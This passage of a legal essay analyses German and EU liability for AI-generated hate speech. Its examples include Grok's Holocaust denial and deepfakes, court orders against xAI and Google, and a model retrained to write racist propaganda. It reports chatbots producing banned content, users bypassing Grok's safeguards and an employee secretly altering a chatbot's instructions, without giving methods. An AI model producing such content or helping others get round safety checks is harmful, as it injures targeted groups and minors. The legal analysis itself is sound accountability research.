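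An employee who secretly rewrites a chatbot's instructions so that it denies the Holocaust would also be a perpetrator, and a German court could treat them much like a person who had typed the post. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's Holocaust denial in May 2025. An engineer who only wanted less cautious answers, and did not think of Holocaust denial, would be negligent at most and would go unpunished.

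Managers are the hardest group to assess. Before the first incident, they will usually say that they trusted the safeguards, often truthfully, but this becomes less believable after several incidents. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a similar product safety case, in which managers had kept selling a leather spray although users were falling ill. The court treated the injuries as negligent at first, but as intentional after a crisis meeting at which the managers had discussed the reports and decided against a recall. Minutes of a similar meeting about a chatbot would be a prosecutor's best evidence of intent. Unlike causing bodily harm, however, incitement to hatred is not punishable when it is merely negligent, so managers would not be liable for that offence for the period before they had intent.

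Even if minutes show that a manager accepted that the software would publish falsehoods, paragraph 3 fits awkwardly, because denying something means making a claim of one's own, and the manager has not claimed anything about Auschwitz. Paragraph 2 is more promising because, through paragraph 6, it also covers making denial content available to the public, whoever composed it, and conditional intent is enough.

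If somebody in charge learns of the post and leaves it online, that is an omission, which Section 13 of the code punishes only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result and the omission is equivalent to an active deed. Whoever controls a company's account probably has such a duty, because only they and the platform can remove the post. Grok's French post about the gas chambers stayed online for at least two days, which is a long time, but the delay is evidence against a responsible employee only if they knew about the post.

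Punishing such omissions raises a technical difficulty because the offence of publishing something is complete as soon as the public can see it. It is therefore not obvious what result a manager can still prevent a day later. Much of Nussbaum's (2025) thesis on social networks, *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Anbietern (innerhalb) sozialer Netzwerke*, addresses this problem, including whether anyone can still take part in an offence after it is complete. He calls criminal posts on otherwise neutral services "digital legacy waste", by analogy with contaminated land.

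Nussbaum also discusses the DSA's exemption for companies that host other people's content. He thinks a provider loses it only by knowing that the content is illegal, not just that it exists. German courts sometimes deny the exemption to a provider that has "adopted" a user's content as its own. Nussbaum rejects this doctrine because he thinks it was wrongly imported from the law on personal statements and is incompatible with EU law. A company whose own chatbot posts Holocaust denial has a more basic problem, because the exemption covers information that users supply, and in case C the user supplied only a question.

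In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) discuss the wave of sexualised deepfakes of real women and minors that Grok produced and spread on X within a few days. They argue that the episode raises a structural question of responsibility beyond individual misconduct, because a single platform has the power to design the system, generate the content and distribute it. They see the episode as a fundamental test of how far criminal law reaches private operators of infrastructure, and they extend the question to Elon Musk as the central decision-maker.

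The argument about combined power over generation and publication is strong on several elements of the offence. Someone who controls both cannot blame an unknown user for the decision to publish, and can check an output before anyone sees it. If that person also decides how permissive the chatbot should be, the problem of many hands becomes smaller. But a prosecutor would still have to prove intent by showing that a particular decision-maker, whether Musk or anyone else, expected criminal posts and accepted them. Announcing new filters after an incident, as xAI did in July 2025, is evidence against such intent, unless internal messages reveal that nobody expected the filters to work.

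The deepfake case is also easier for prosecutors than case C would be. Users asked for those images on purpose, so there were perpetrators whom the company's staff could have aided. xAI responded by restricting the function to paying users. According to the University of Passau, Steffen Herbold, the computer scientist who led the Passau team, doubted that this was enough because people could easily get round Grok's safeguards.

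### Case D: the altered open-weight model

The programmer in case D has the clearest intent of anyone on the technical side, but he may still be hard to convict. His model has no everyday purpose, so the lenient rule for professional services does not help him. The Passau group regards the intent to support users' crimes as obvious when a model is built specifically to make child abuse images. A model trained to write racist propaganda is comparable, particularly if its maker advertises it as a way to fill comment sections.

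A programmer can be guilty of aiding only if someone else commits the offence. The prosecutor would therefore have to find at least one user who published a hateful text and prove that the text came from the model. It is seldom possible to tell from a short text which program produced it, so the proof would probably have to come from the user's computer.

It would be simpler to convict the person who released the model for the release itself. He clearly disseminated the files, but it is doubtful whether they are hateful content. The legal definition of content includes whatever a data carrier contains. A model consists of billions of numbers from which a computer can calculate hateful sentences, among many others. Nobody who opens the file can read an insult there, though one could argue that the numbers contain the propaganda used in training in compressed form. But a German court may not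 stretch a criminal provision beyond its wording, because Section 1 of the Criminal Code allows punishment only for acts that the law had already made criminal.

Other parts of the code strengthen this objection. Parliament has created separate offences for making or supplying tools for forging money (Section 149) and for hacking (Section 202c), but none for machines that produce text inciting hatred. If the ban on what a tool produces already covered the tool itself, those two offences would be largely unnecessary.

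The programmer can easily lose this defence. If he publishes the training texts with the model, or a page of sample outputs to show how well it works, he is disseminating hateful content in the ordinary way. He can also lose it by hosting the model himself and selling access to activists, because he then supplies finished texts. If he does so to enable his customers to spread them, he is a perpetrator under paragraph 2, and the prosecution does not have to prove that any customer spread them.

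Section 127 might also apply. This fairly new offence covers running an internet trading platform whose purpose is to make certain crimes possible, including incitement to hatred. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider applying it to sites where users obtain and share abuse images from a specialised model, but note that the courts have not yet clarified its limits. The offence might cover a site that offers a collection of hate models and lets users exchange their output. Offering a single model file on a general-purpose download site does not look much like running a trading platform.

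The developer of the original model is unlikely to be liable for case D, because he did not make the change and releasing a useful model that somebody could misuse is an ordinary risk. A researcher who builds the same hate model to train software that detects propaganda could rely on the exemption for science, at least when sharing the model with colleagues. Putting it online without restriction would make that purpose harder to believe.

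### Reaching providers abroad

Many of the people who decide how the best-known chatbots work live in the United States, where most of this speech is legal. German criminal law applies in principle to offences committed in Germany, whatever the offender's nationality. Hefendehl explains in *Das Strafrecht in seinen internationalen Bezügen* that this is because everyone has to respect the laws of the country they are in. Deciding where an online offence takes place is difficult. Under Section 9 of the code, it takes place where the offender acted and where a result occurs, if that result is an element of the offence.

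Case B is the easiest to bring under German law, because Section 9 treats aiding as committed both where the aider acted and where the main offence took place. If a user in Berlin posts the text, a manager who intentionally helped him from California falls under German law, wherever the servers are.

In case C there may be no German user for the manager to aid. The manager would be a perpetrator who acted in California, so a prosecutor would need to show that the offence had a result in Germany. The BGH ruling of December 2000, on Holocaust denial that the Australian Fredrick Töben had put online, would have made that possible. The judges decided that a concrete capacity to disturb the peace in Germany was itself a result that occurred there. On that view, German law would cover almost any denial post that people in Germany can read.

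The same court has since effectively, though not formally, abandoned this approach. In 2014 it held that a man who had uploaded swastikas to YouTube from the Czech Republic had not acted in Germany, because a person acts where he is at the time. The 2016 decision about a speech in Switzerland concerned Holocaust denial. The judges reasoned that a statement that is merely capable of disturbing the peace has not yet produced any result that could have a location.

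Parliament's 2021 rule on hateful content from abroad, in Section 5, closed only part of the gap. Unlike some other rules on foreign offences, it applies even if the act is legal where the offender committed it, according to teaching material from the Universität Tübingen (2025). But it covers only German nationals and people whose livelihood is in Germany. If a German engineer and her American manager at a provider in San Francisco jointly decide to let its chatbot publish Holocaust denial, knowing what will happen, the rule oddly covers the engineer but not the manager. In case D, it would cover a German programmer living abroad if a court accepted that his files were hateful content.

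The rule also leaves out the 15-year-old, because it mentions disseminating content and making it available to the public but not giving it to a minor. A prosecutor could instead argue that Germany is the place of the offence under Section 9 because a minor received the text there, and that this receipt, unlike a mere danger to the peace, is a result that belongs to the offence. That reading seems reasonable but is untested for chatbots.

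Section 6 of the German criminal code allows German authorities to prosecute the distribution of child abuse images anywhere in the world, even if neither the offender nor the act has any link to Germany. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues rightly warn providers of image models that hosting a model abroad is no protection. Section 6 does not cover incitement to hatred under Section 130. The remaining general rule, in Section 7, usually requires the act to be a crime where the offender committed it, which excludes most hateful speech in the United States but not Holocaust denial in Austria or France.

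Having jurisdiction does not guarantee that Germany can bring a defendant to court. German police could arrest Töben in 1999 because he had travelled to Mannheim. British police detained him at Heathrow in 2008 on a German warrant, but a London judge rejected it because it contained too little detail. The United States normally extradites people only for acts that are also crimes there, so an American manager under investigation in Germany would mainly risk arrest when travelling to Europe.

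## Holding the company responsible without convicting anyone

German courts cannot convict a company, but they can order it to stop spreading a claim that its chatbot made up, and regulators can fine it. For most of these measures, it matters whether a chatbot's answer is the company's own content or a user's content that the company hosts.

### Whose content is it?

The DSA exempts providers from liability only for content that users supply. If a chatbot's answers are the provider's own content, the provider has no more protection than a newspaper has for its own articles.

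In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's state media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) conclude that answers from AI search engines and from chatbots with a search function are normally the provider's own content. This is clearest when the model invents a claim, because no third party wrote it. They take the same view of summaries, because when a chatbot reduces an academic article to bullet points, the article's author did not write those points and may not agree with them. The exception is text that readers can clearly recognise as someone else's, such as a marked quotation.

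A provider could reply that the user supplied the request. That argument is reasonable if the user pasted in a hateful leaflet and asked the system to correct the spelling, since nearly all of the content came from the user, but it is weak if the user only asked what happened at Auschwitz.

Oster and Busch rely partly on a 2013 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about the search terms Google suggests as a user types. The judges treated these suggestions as Google's own content because its program had combined the words. But they required Google to check a suggestion only after someone had complained about it. Providers can cite this limit to argue that they, too, should be responsible only after a warning.

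### The Hamburg order

On 6 August 2025 Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. One was Campact, the campaign group that had lobbied for the electoral clause in Section 130. The post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports for the claim that a high share of Campact's money came from federal funds. Campact denies receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

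On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court (Landgericht, or LG) prohibited the operator of the Grok account from spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The published order omits the operator's name, but a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, identifies it as xAI. Each further breach can cost the company up to 250,000 euros.

The judges thought readers would take a chatbot's post seriously as a statement of fact, particularly because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. They then held that the operator is responsible for what the AI posts on its account, and that it had in any case adopted the claim about Campact by presenting it there. Nussbaum rejects this idea of adoption where users wrote the content, but his objection is weaker here because no user wrote the claim.

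The order is a limited precedent. The court issued it in urgent proceedings without an oral hearing, and explained in only two sentences why the operator was responsible. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the facts, so the judges treated the claim as untrue without examining Campact's finances. The case also concerned one association's reputation and a public post, not hatred against a group or an answer that only one user could see.

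### The Munich ruling on Google

A Munich court explained its reasoning much more fully in LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May. In January 2026, someone had searched Google for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with search results, began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, although none of the web pages listed as sources made that link.

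The judges rejected Google's argument that it was only showing other people's information and that readers could check the sources. They said the overview had its own wording and structure and advised readers what to do, and that only Google could influence the AI behind it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can make a publisher liable even if the article corrects it. They also said that people need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without generated summaries.

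The judges also pointed out that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the claims. This argument would also apply to AI-generated hatred, since a user who asks an honest question has done nothing wrong either.

The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained. The publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form on 2 February, and three weeks later Google was still asking for more information. The case therefore does not establish that a provider is responsible from the moment an answer appears.

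Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the false claim ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, announcing an appeal, so the dispute will probably continue. Oster and Busch cite two more regional court decisions that also support holding companies liable, one on false business information and another on song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

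This kind of injunction does not require fault. The Munich judges did not ask whether anyone at Google knew of the error when it appeared, or wanted it. Treating an answer as the company's own therefore removes a defence, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a particular person had intent.

### Does the DSA apply to chatbots at all?

If chatbot answers are the provider's own content, the company loses the DSA's protection but may also escape its duties. These include running a system for reporting illegal content and, for the largest services, assessing the risks they create. Oster and Busch criticise this result because they think precautions matter more for an automated system than liability for each answer. They give the example of a chatbot that spreads invented claims before an election. Most false claims are legal, so liability does little to prevent them. Liability leaves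 a smaller gap for incitement, which is illegal anyway.

The European Commission evidently believes that the DSA can cover chatbots. According to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, it has designated ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's additional rules. Oster and Busch, who wrote while the Commission was still considering the designation, thought it would be open to legal challenge but saw serious arguments for it. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format. Lawmakers adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and probably would have included such services had they foreseen them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

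The dispute matters less for Grok's public posts, because X has duties under the DSA as a social network, whatever the chatbot's legal status.

Companies can also invoke freedom of expression. Some German scholars think this freedom does not cover generated content. Oster and Busch disagree, because people may choose the means by which they communicate, including AI. The model has no rights, but its operator does. Oster and Busch expect courts to give more protection to outputs that more closely reflect a human decision. A provider would have a weak case defending an unplanned post that denies the Holocaust, because no human chose the message and the constitution does not protect proven falsehoods.

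### Who can act, and how much it can cost

| Route | Who acts | Against whom | What they must show | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil injunction | The person or organisation harmed | Whoever is responsible for the statement | A violation of their own rights; no fault needed | €250,000 for each later breach |
| Corporate fine | Prosecutors and courts | The company | An intentional offence by a senior person, or poor supervision that allowed an offence | Normally €10 million |
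| Youth media law | State media authorities | The provider of the content | Banned content; for a fine, also intent or negligence | €500,000, or half that for negligence |
| DSA | The Commission for the largest services, national authorities for others | Platforms and other online intermediaries | A breach of the service's duties | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act, most capable models | The Commission | The provider of the model | An intentional or negligent breach of the duties for such models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

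The percentages matter most for large companies. For a company with a turnover of one billion euros, 6 per cent is 60 million euros, six times the normal maximum corporate fine. But officials rarely impose the maximum.

### Corporate fines

Corporate fines in Germany depend on human wrongdoing. Section 30 of the OWiG allows a fine if a senior person, such as a director or department head, commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. If a senior manager knowingly left a chatbot's Holocaust denial online because the controversy attracted users, both the company and the manager could be fined.

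Prosecutors can pursue the company even if they drop the case against the manager for reasons such as minor guilt. They do not always have to identify which manager committed the offence, as long as it is certain that one of them did. This only partly solves the problem of many hands, because at least one manager must still have met every condition of the offence.

Section 130 of the OWiG, a different law from Section 130 of the Criminal Code, applies when the owner or management fails to take reasonable supervisory precautions and somebody in the business then commits an offence that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. The failure to supervise need only be negligent.

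This provision would suit a case where an employee secretly rewrites a chatbot's instructions so that it denies the Holocaust. If one person could make the change alone, without review or any alert, the company might be liable even though its managers knew nothing. But someone in the business must still have committed an offence, so the provision would normally not apply if the employee had only wanted less cautious answers, or if the model produced the denial without anyone having tampered with it.

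There is also some doubt whether a general ban that applies to everyone, such as the ban on incitement, counts as a duty of the business. Lawyers who think it does usually require the offence to be closely connected with the company's activities. A chatbot provider whose business is to generate and publish text should meet that condition more easily than a bakery whose employee posts hatred from an office computer.

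A fine can exceed the ten-million-euro maximum, because it should be larger than the profit the company made from the offence. But it would be difficult to calculate how much a company earned from one hateful post.

### Youth media law

The German states have an agreement on protecting young people in the media, the Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag (JMStV). Despite its name, it bans some content even for adults. Section 4 prohibits incitement to hatred and denial of the Nazi genocide, in wording close to that of the Criminal Code. These bans apply whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

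A state media authority can object to such content, prohibit it or have it blocked. It does not need to prove what a manager knew. Negligence is enough for a fine, though not for a conviction. Releasing a chatbot without testing how it answers obvious questions about the Holocaust might count as negligence.

Oster and Busch conclude that the media authorities may use these powers against AI search engines, since the answers are the provider's own. Media law concerns communication with the public, and they argue that a chatbot's answers qualify because the service answers huge numbers of people, even though each conversation seems individual. If courts accept this, the authorities could act even against answers that only one user sees, which Section 130 of the Criminal Code hardly covers.

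This law therefore fits hateful chatbot answers better than the other routes, but its sanctions are modest and its reach is uncertain. EU law generally leaves supervision of online services to the country where they are established. X serves European users through an Irish company, which limits what a German media authority can do. A provider with no base in the EU cannot rely on that rule, but a German authority may have trouble collecting a fine from it. The Commission could also claim priority if it considers the DSA applicable.

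### Duties for systems

The DSA and the AI Act mainly regulate how a company runs its service, so one illegal post is not usually a breach. Under the DSA, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must look for serious risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. One of these risks is the spread of illegal content, including anything that violates a member state's law. This includes incitement under Section 130, although the DSA does not name it.

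The AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

These rules mainly address risks other than hatred. An accompanying voluntary code requires providers to examine four: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the Act's introductory recitals mention illegal and discriminatory content as a possible risk, so the Commission could argue that a model that readily produces incitement on a large scale falls under these duties. It would need evidence of a widespread problem, not just a few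 embarrassing answers.

The AI Act offers little to someone directly harmed by a chatbot. The Munich court noted that the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority, but that such complaints don't replace ordinary lawsuits.

### What authorities have done about Grok

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), after users had used its chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the case was still open as of 3 December.

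Vergnolle, a legal scholar, treats the case primarily as one about sexual images of children, of which Grok generated at least 23,000. But one of her main findings would matter just as much for hatred. X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok as a risk in any of them. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission agrees, other platforms would also have to include their chatbots, and to consider Holocaust denial as well as sexual images.

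Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. A team that small would probably have struggled with any kind of illegal content. Still, she expects enforcement to be harder for content whose illegality is more disputed, and asks what the DSA can achieve there if it fails with child abuse images.

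The Commission has already fined X 120 million euros, the first penalty under the DSA, in a case unrelated to Grok or hatred. Regulators considered the blue checkmarks on X accounts deceptive. In September, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X was challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department had applied to support the challenge. The Commission can expect similar opposition if it penalises X over Grok.

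The Paris investigation is more closely connected to hatred. It began with suspicions about X's algorithms and data, and prosecutors later added Grok's post about the gas chambers. French police and Europol searched X's Paris office in February 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) listed Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children among the subjects of the inquiry.

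Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. The prosecutors then handed the case to investigating judges, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May. They asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Reuters mentioned child abuse images and sexual deepfakes but not Holocaust denial, which suggests the sexual images had become more prominent in the case. Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated.

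By late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Her call appears in a book due out in September (Noude, 2026, in *Elon Musk*).

French courts, unlike German ones, can convict companies of crimes. But this would be of limited use for the post about Auschwitz, because Holocaust denial is an offence under France's press law of 1881, which largely exempts companies from criminal liability. No such exemption applies to sexual images, so a prosecutor would probably find it easier to convict a company over Grok's images than over the chatbot's Holocaust denial.

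### A ban on what a system can do

The scandal over Grok's images also contributed to an EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude or sexual images without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, for which a company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

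The main difference from Section 130 is that the ban applies to the tool. A provider can break it by offering a system that undresses people in images, before anyone has posted one and even if nobody can identify a particular victim. The authorities do not have to prove that a manager helped a particular user commit a crime. They can examine the system, test requests and check its safeguards.

This approach could have been too broad, because many ordinary image generators can produce a nude picture if a user gets around the filters. The European Parliament therefore proposed in March 2026 to exempt systems with effective measures to stop such images. A provider's testing and filtering would then determine whether it could sell the product, rather than only being evidence of what its managers intended.

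The ban does not cover hateful text. Vergnolle doubts it was the best response even to sexual images, because Europe could first have enforced its existing rules.

### When a company chatbot denies the Holocaust

Suppose a user on X asks Grok in German what the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for. Grok falsely posts that they served only for disinfection and that nobody was gassed. The post stays online for two days and a million people see it. Nobody at the company intended or expected such an answer.

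The quickest route is probably a civil injunction. Campact could sue because Grok had made a false claim about it, while the post about Auschwitz names no living person. However, in 1979 the Federal Court of Justice held that denying the murder of the Jews insults every person of Jewish descent living in Germany. The claimant in that case was born after the war and had lost his Jewish grandfather at Auschwitz. Someone in his position could ask a court to prohibit Grok's statement. On the reasoning of the Hamburg order, the company could not avoid responsibility by saying that software wrote it.

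The injunction would also cover later posts that made essentially the same claim in different words. This matters because a chatbot can phrase one falsehood in many ways. But the injunction would not help against other kinds of hatred. If Grok called all refugees vermin, an individual refugee would normally have no claim, because the group is too large for the insult to count as directed at each member.

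A media authority could act without waiting for anyone to sue. It would need to show that the post denied the genocide and was capable of disturbing the public peace, which is not difficult for a claim about Auschwitz that a million people have seen. To impose a fine, it would also have to show that the company was negligent. The company might argue that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and that this was a rare failure. That defence is much weaker now than it would have been before May 2025, when Grok first posted Holocaust denial.

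A corporate fine is unlikely on these facts because nobody had intent. This would change if a senior manager learned of the post on the first day and deliberately left it online, and a court accepted this omission as an offence. The manager would also have to be subject to German criminal law, which is doubtful for an American working in California.

Under the DSA, the Commission would not have to prove anything about the manager. It could ask whether X had considered that Grok might deny the Holocaust, how quickly it responded to users' reports, and what it changed afterwards. The missing risk assessments would be stronger evidence than the post. The AI Act would add little unless tests showed that the underlying model often produced such claims, and the nudification ban would not apply.

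All of these routes are slow by the standards of social media. When the Hamburg court issued its order, Grok's post about Campact had been online for seven weeks. The Commission investigated X for two years before first fining it, and its case over Grok has been open for more than ten months.

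## Should the law be extended to generated content?

Section 130 works well enough for case B, in which a man generates a hateful text and posts it. It is harder to apply to case C, where a company's chatbot publicly denies the Holocaust although nobody intended it to, and to case D, where a programmer releases a model that he has retrained to write racist propaganda. In case A, the man commits no offence because he keeps the text on his laptop. Some people would call this a gap in the law, and others would say he should be free to do so.

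Parliament could respond in at least five ways. It could keep punishing only people who publish hateful content, or it could also punish people for generating it. It could make managers criminally liable for reckless failures, or give companies safety duties and fine them for breaches. Or it could remove all limits on what models may generate and leave the matter to the market.

### Reasons that do not depend on a speaker

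Some of the reasons for Section 130 apply equally when no person composed the words. A Muslim family that sees a poster calling Muslims vermin loses the same assurance, in Waldron's sense, whether a person or a program wrote it. Most passers-by could not tell the difference. If the family knows that a program malfunctioned, the harm is somewhat smaller, because the poster is no longer evidence that a neighbour hates them. But it can still encourage people who already hate Muslims.

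The argument from public peace also holds for generated content. The Constitutional Court is concerned with statements that intimidate people or lower an audience's inhibitions, and both are effects on readers. If a chatbot praised Hitler in the middle of a cake recipe, the praise might fall under the court's exception for remarks nobody can take seriously. Grok's post about Auschwitz would not, because it sounded like a technical explanation.

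But imposing a criminal sentence means blaming a particular person for doing something wrong, and in case C there may be no one who did, even if many people read the post. That is a reason to prefer measures that stop or prevent such posts without convicting anyone.

Dworkin's objection to hate speech laws also applies somewhat less strongly to generated content. If a company has to keep its own account from denying the Holocaust, no citizen loses the chance to argue against a law in his own words. Readers may lose something they wanted to read, but that is a different and usually weaker complaint.

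The table shows how each option would work in the four cases. Every option leaves Section 130 in place for people who publish hateful content themselves.

| Option | Case A: private text | Case B: the user posts it | Case C: the company's account | Case D: the altered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punish only people who publish | No offence, unless staff accepted that minors would receive such content | User guilty | Usually nobody guilty | Programmer hard to convict |
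| Punish generation | User guilty, even at 15 | User guilty before he posts anything | No change if the user asked an honest question | Programmer guilty for his test outputs, users if the police find them |
| Punish reckless providers | Managers guilty if they ignored warnings about minors | User guilty, managers too if they ignored obvious misuse | Managers guilty if they ignored earlier incidents | Little change, because the programmer acts on purpose |
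| Safety duties with fines | Company must test its service, especially for minors | User guilty, company fined if its safeguards were poor | Company fined if its safeguards were poor | Original developer must test, but nobody controls the altered copy |
| No limits on models | Lawful | User guilty | Left to customers and advertisers | Lawful |

### Punishing only people who publish

Cornelius Prittwitz, who opposes new speech offences, would presumably be content with the first option, as would Mustafa Oğlakcıoğlu. In the lecture that Seum and Rückert summarise, Oğlakcıoğlu called criminal law a last resort and saw a contradiction in using coercion to defend something as liberal as democracy. He also pointed out that mere suspicion of a crime can damage a person's reputation, mental health and trust in the legal system.

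The best argument for this option is that a hateful text does its damage when somebody publishes it. A court can then look at what the person published, where, and for whom, without needing a theory of how the text was produced.

Elon Musk took a similar position on his own product, Grok, saying that people who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (DiResta and Szóka, *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, 2026). xAI has since begun suing users who it alleges bypassed Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

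Holding the publisher responsible makes sense in case B. In case C, however, the publisher is the company. Anyone who thinks responsibility should follow the decision to publish should also want a way to hold a company responsible when it has automated that decision, and Section 130 provides none. The first option is therefore sound for case B, but it leaves case C to civil courts and regulators.

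### Punishing generation

After Thomas Goger, the Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, gave a talk on generative AI in Erlangen in March 2024, Oğlakcıoğlu asked him whether the law could solve some problems of attribution by punishing people at an earlier stage. Goger saw no objection in principle but thought this would go too far in some cases.

The jugendschutz.net testers make the best argument for extending the law, although they do not ask for this. They warn in *Grok* that when a chatbot produces Nazi symbols or Holocaust denial without comment, the material seems harmless, especially to young people, and people become more willing to share it. Minors may then publish something criminal without realising it. If parliament no longer required proof under paragraph 2 that the user planned to spread the text, the police could intervene earlier.

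But a text that nobody else reads does not intimidate anyone or undermine anyone's assurance. It resembles a diary entry, and German law does not punish people for hateful diaries. Child abuse images are illegal even in private, but the comparison is weak. Those images often record the abuse of a real child, and people who collect them create demand for more, whereas a racist essay on a laptop has no such victim.

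The offence would also apply to many people it should not punish. In the jugendschutz.net test, Grok suggested racist messages to the supposed schoolboys, so a 15-year-old who tapped on such a suggestion would commit an offence. Teachers and novelists would depend on exemptions and would have to explain their purpose to the police.

Enforcement would be close to impossible. If a single service received ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 asked for a text that would be criminal if published, there would be 365,000 such requests a year. Prosecutors can probably handle 7,000 to 9,000 Section 130 cases a year, so one service would produce at least forty times the present caseload. Finding these requests would also mean reading private conversations. DiResta and Szóka raise a related problem in American law, where a court may throw out evidence if the state forced a company to search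 its users' messages without a warrant.

This option has the weakest case of the five because it abandons the connection to an audience, and both main justifications of Section 130 depend on that connection.

### Punishing reckless providers

Susanne Beck and Maximilian Nussbaum have raised the question behind the third option in their work on the Grok deepfakes, but this does not amount to proposing a new offence. German law has no exact equivalent of recklessness. The closest concept is gross negligence, which the criminal code already punishes in people who fail to notice that they are laundering money.

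The advantage of making gross negligence sufficient for an offence is that a manager could no longer protect himself by never asking for a test report, which may be the safer choice at present. Even without a conviction, the company could be fined, normally up to five million euros, if a senior manager committed a grossly negligent offence.

This would help in case C, though it would make little difference the first time the chatbot denied the Holocaust. A manager would have a poor defence if their chatbot had already done so twice and they released an update without checking whether it would do so again. It would add little in case D, because the programmer's state of mind is not the difficulty there.

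Two objections seem hard to answer. The first is that it would be odd to send a manager to prison for carelessness about a text he never saw while a user who carelessly posted it goes free. Parliament could reply that the manager runs a dangerous machine for millions of people, and that it already punishes negligence in running a factory. The second objection is that incitement is harder to identify than a factory explosion, as German judges showed when they disagreed about a poster in Augsburg.

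The other objection is that fear of prosecution would lead managers to remove lawful material. DiResta and Szóka, writing about sexual images, expect strict liability with heavy sanctions to have this effect on companies. Gross negligence is a much milder standard, but the threat of a personal criminal record would still encourage this. If parliament wanted this offence at all, it should limit it to outputs that the company itself publishes or gives to minors, and to managers who ignored specific warnings. Even then, the offence would rarely reach managers in California.

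### Safety duties with fines

The jugendschutz.net testers suggest new legal requirements and sanctions specifically for AI services that produce hatred and extremism. As evidence that providers could comply, they point to other chatbots and to Grok's stricter behaviour in 2025.

DiResta, who studies online abuse at Georgetown University, and Szóka, who heads the think tank TechFreedom, reach a similar position from a more libertarian starting point. They want safeguards against abuse rather than bans on image generators or platforms. For sexual images of children, they recommend that outside auditors check the training data and that Congress shield people who test models in good faith from prosecution. The research exemption in Section 130 already offers similar protection for tests involving hateful text.

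A duty of this kind suits harm for which no individual is to blame. A regulator can test a chatbot with a few thousand questions before any harm occurs, and nobody has to work out what a manager was thinking. That is a real advantage in case C. The duty would also help the 15-year-old in case A, because a provider would have to test what its service offers teenagers. In case B it would matter only if the safeguards were poor, and the user would still be responsible for the post.

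Much of this already exists under the DSA and the AI Act. The main change would be to name incitement as a risk that every large chatbot provider must examine, whether or not a court decides that the DSA applies to chatbots.

Goger is sceptical about legislation of this type. He thinks the AI Act's rules are too static and were debated for so long that the technology had moved on by the end. This is a fair criticism of rules that prescribe particular techniques, but it applies less to a rule that sets how a service must perform in a test, because the regulator can change the test questions without going back to parliament. However, such a rule gives officials considerable power over what models may generate, which is what supporters of the fifth option fear most.

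### Leaving models to the market

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. His fear of government control is reasonable, because a ministry that can tell every chatbot how to discuss immigration has more influence over what citizens read than any censor who had to deal with newspapers one by one.

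Supporters can add that companies restrain themselves. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which were silly but legal, Google switched off the function until it could repair it, although no law required this. Advertisers and business customers dislike scandals, and most of the large providers have decided that hateful content hurts sales.

Hateful content often harms people who are not the company's customers. A chatbot that amuses its subscribers by insulting refugees, for example, may be profitable. Musk called demands to restrain Grok's image generator an attempt to suppress free speech, and DiResta and Szóka attribute whatever he eventually changed to foreign regulators and public anger rather than to his own judgement. They were writing about sexual images, but the incentive is the same. The market therefore seems to restrain companies that want a respectable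 reputation, but not a company that profits from lacking one.

### Whose freedom of speech?

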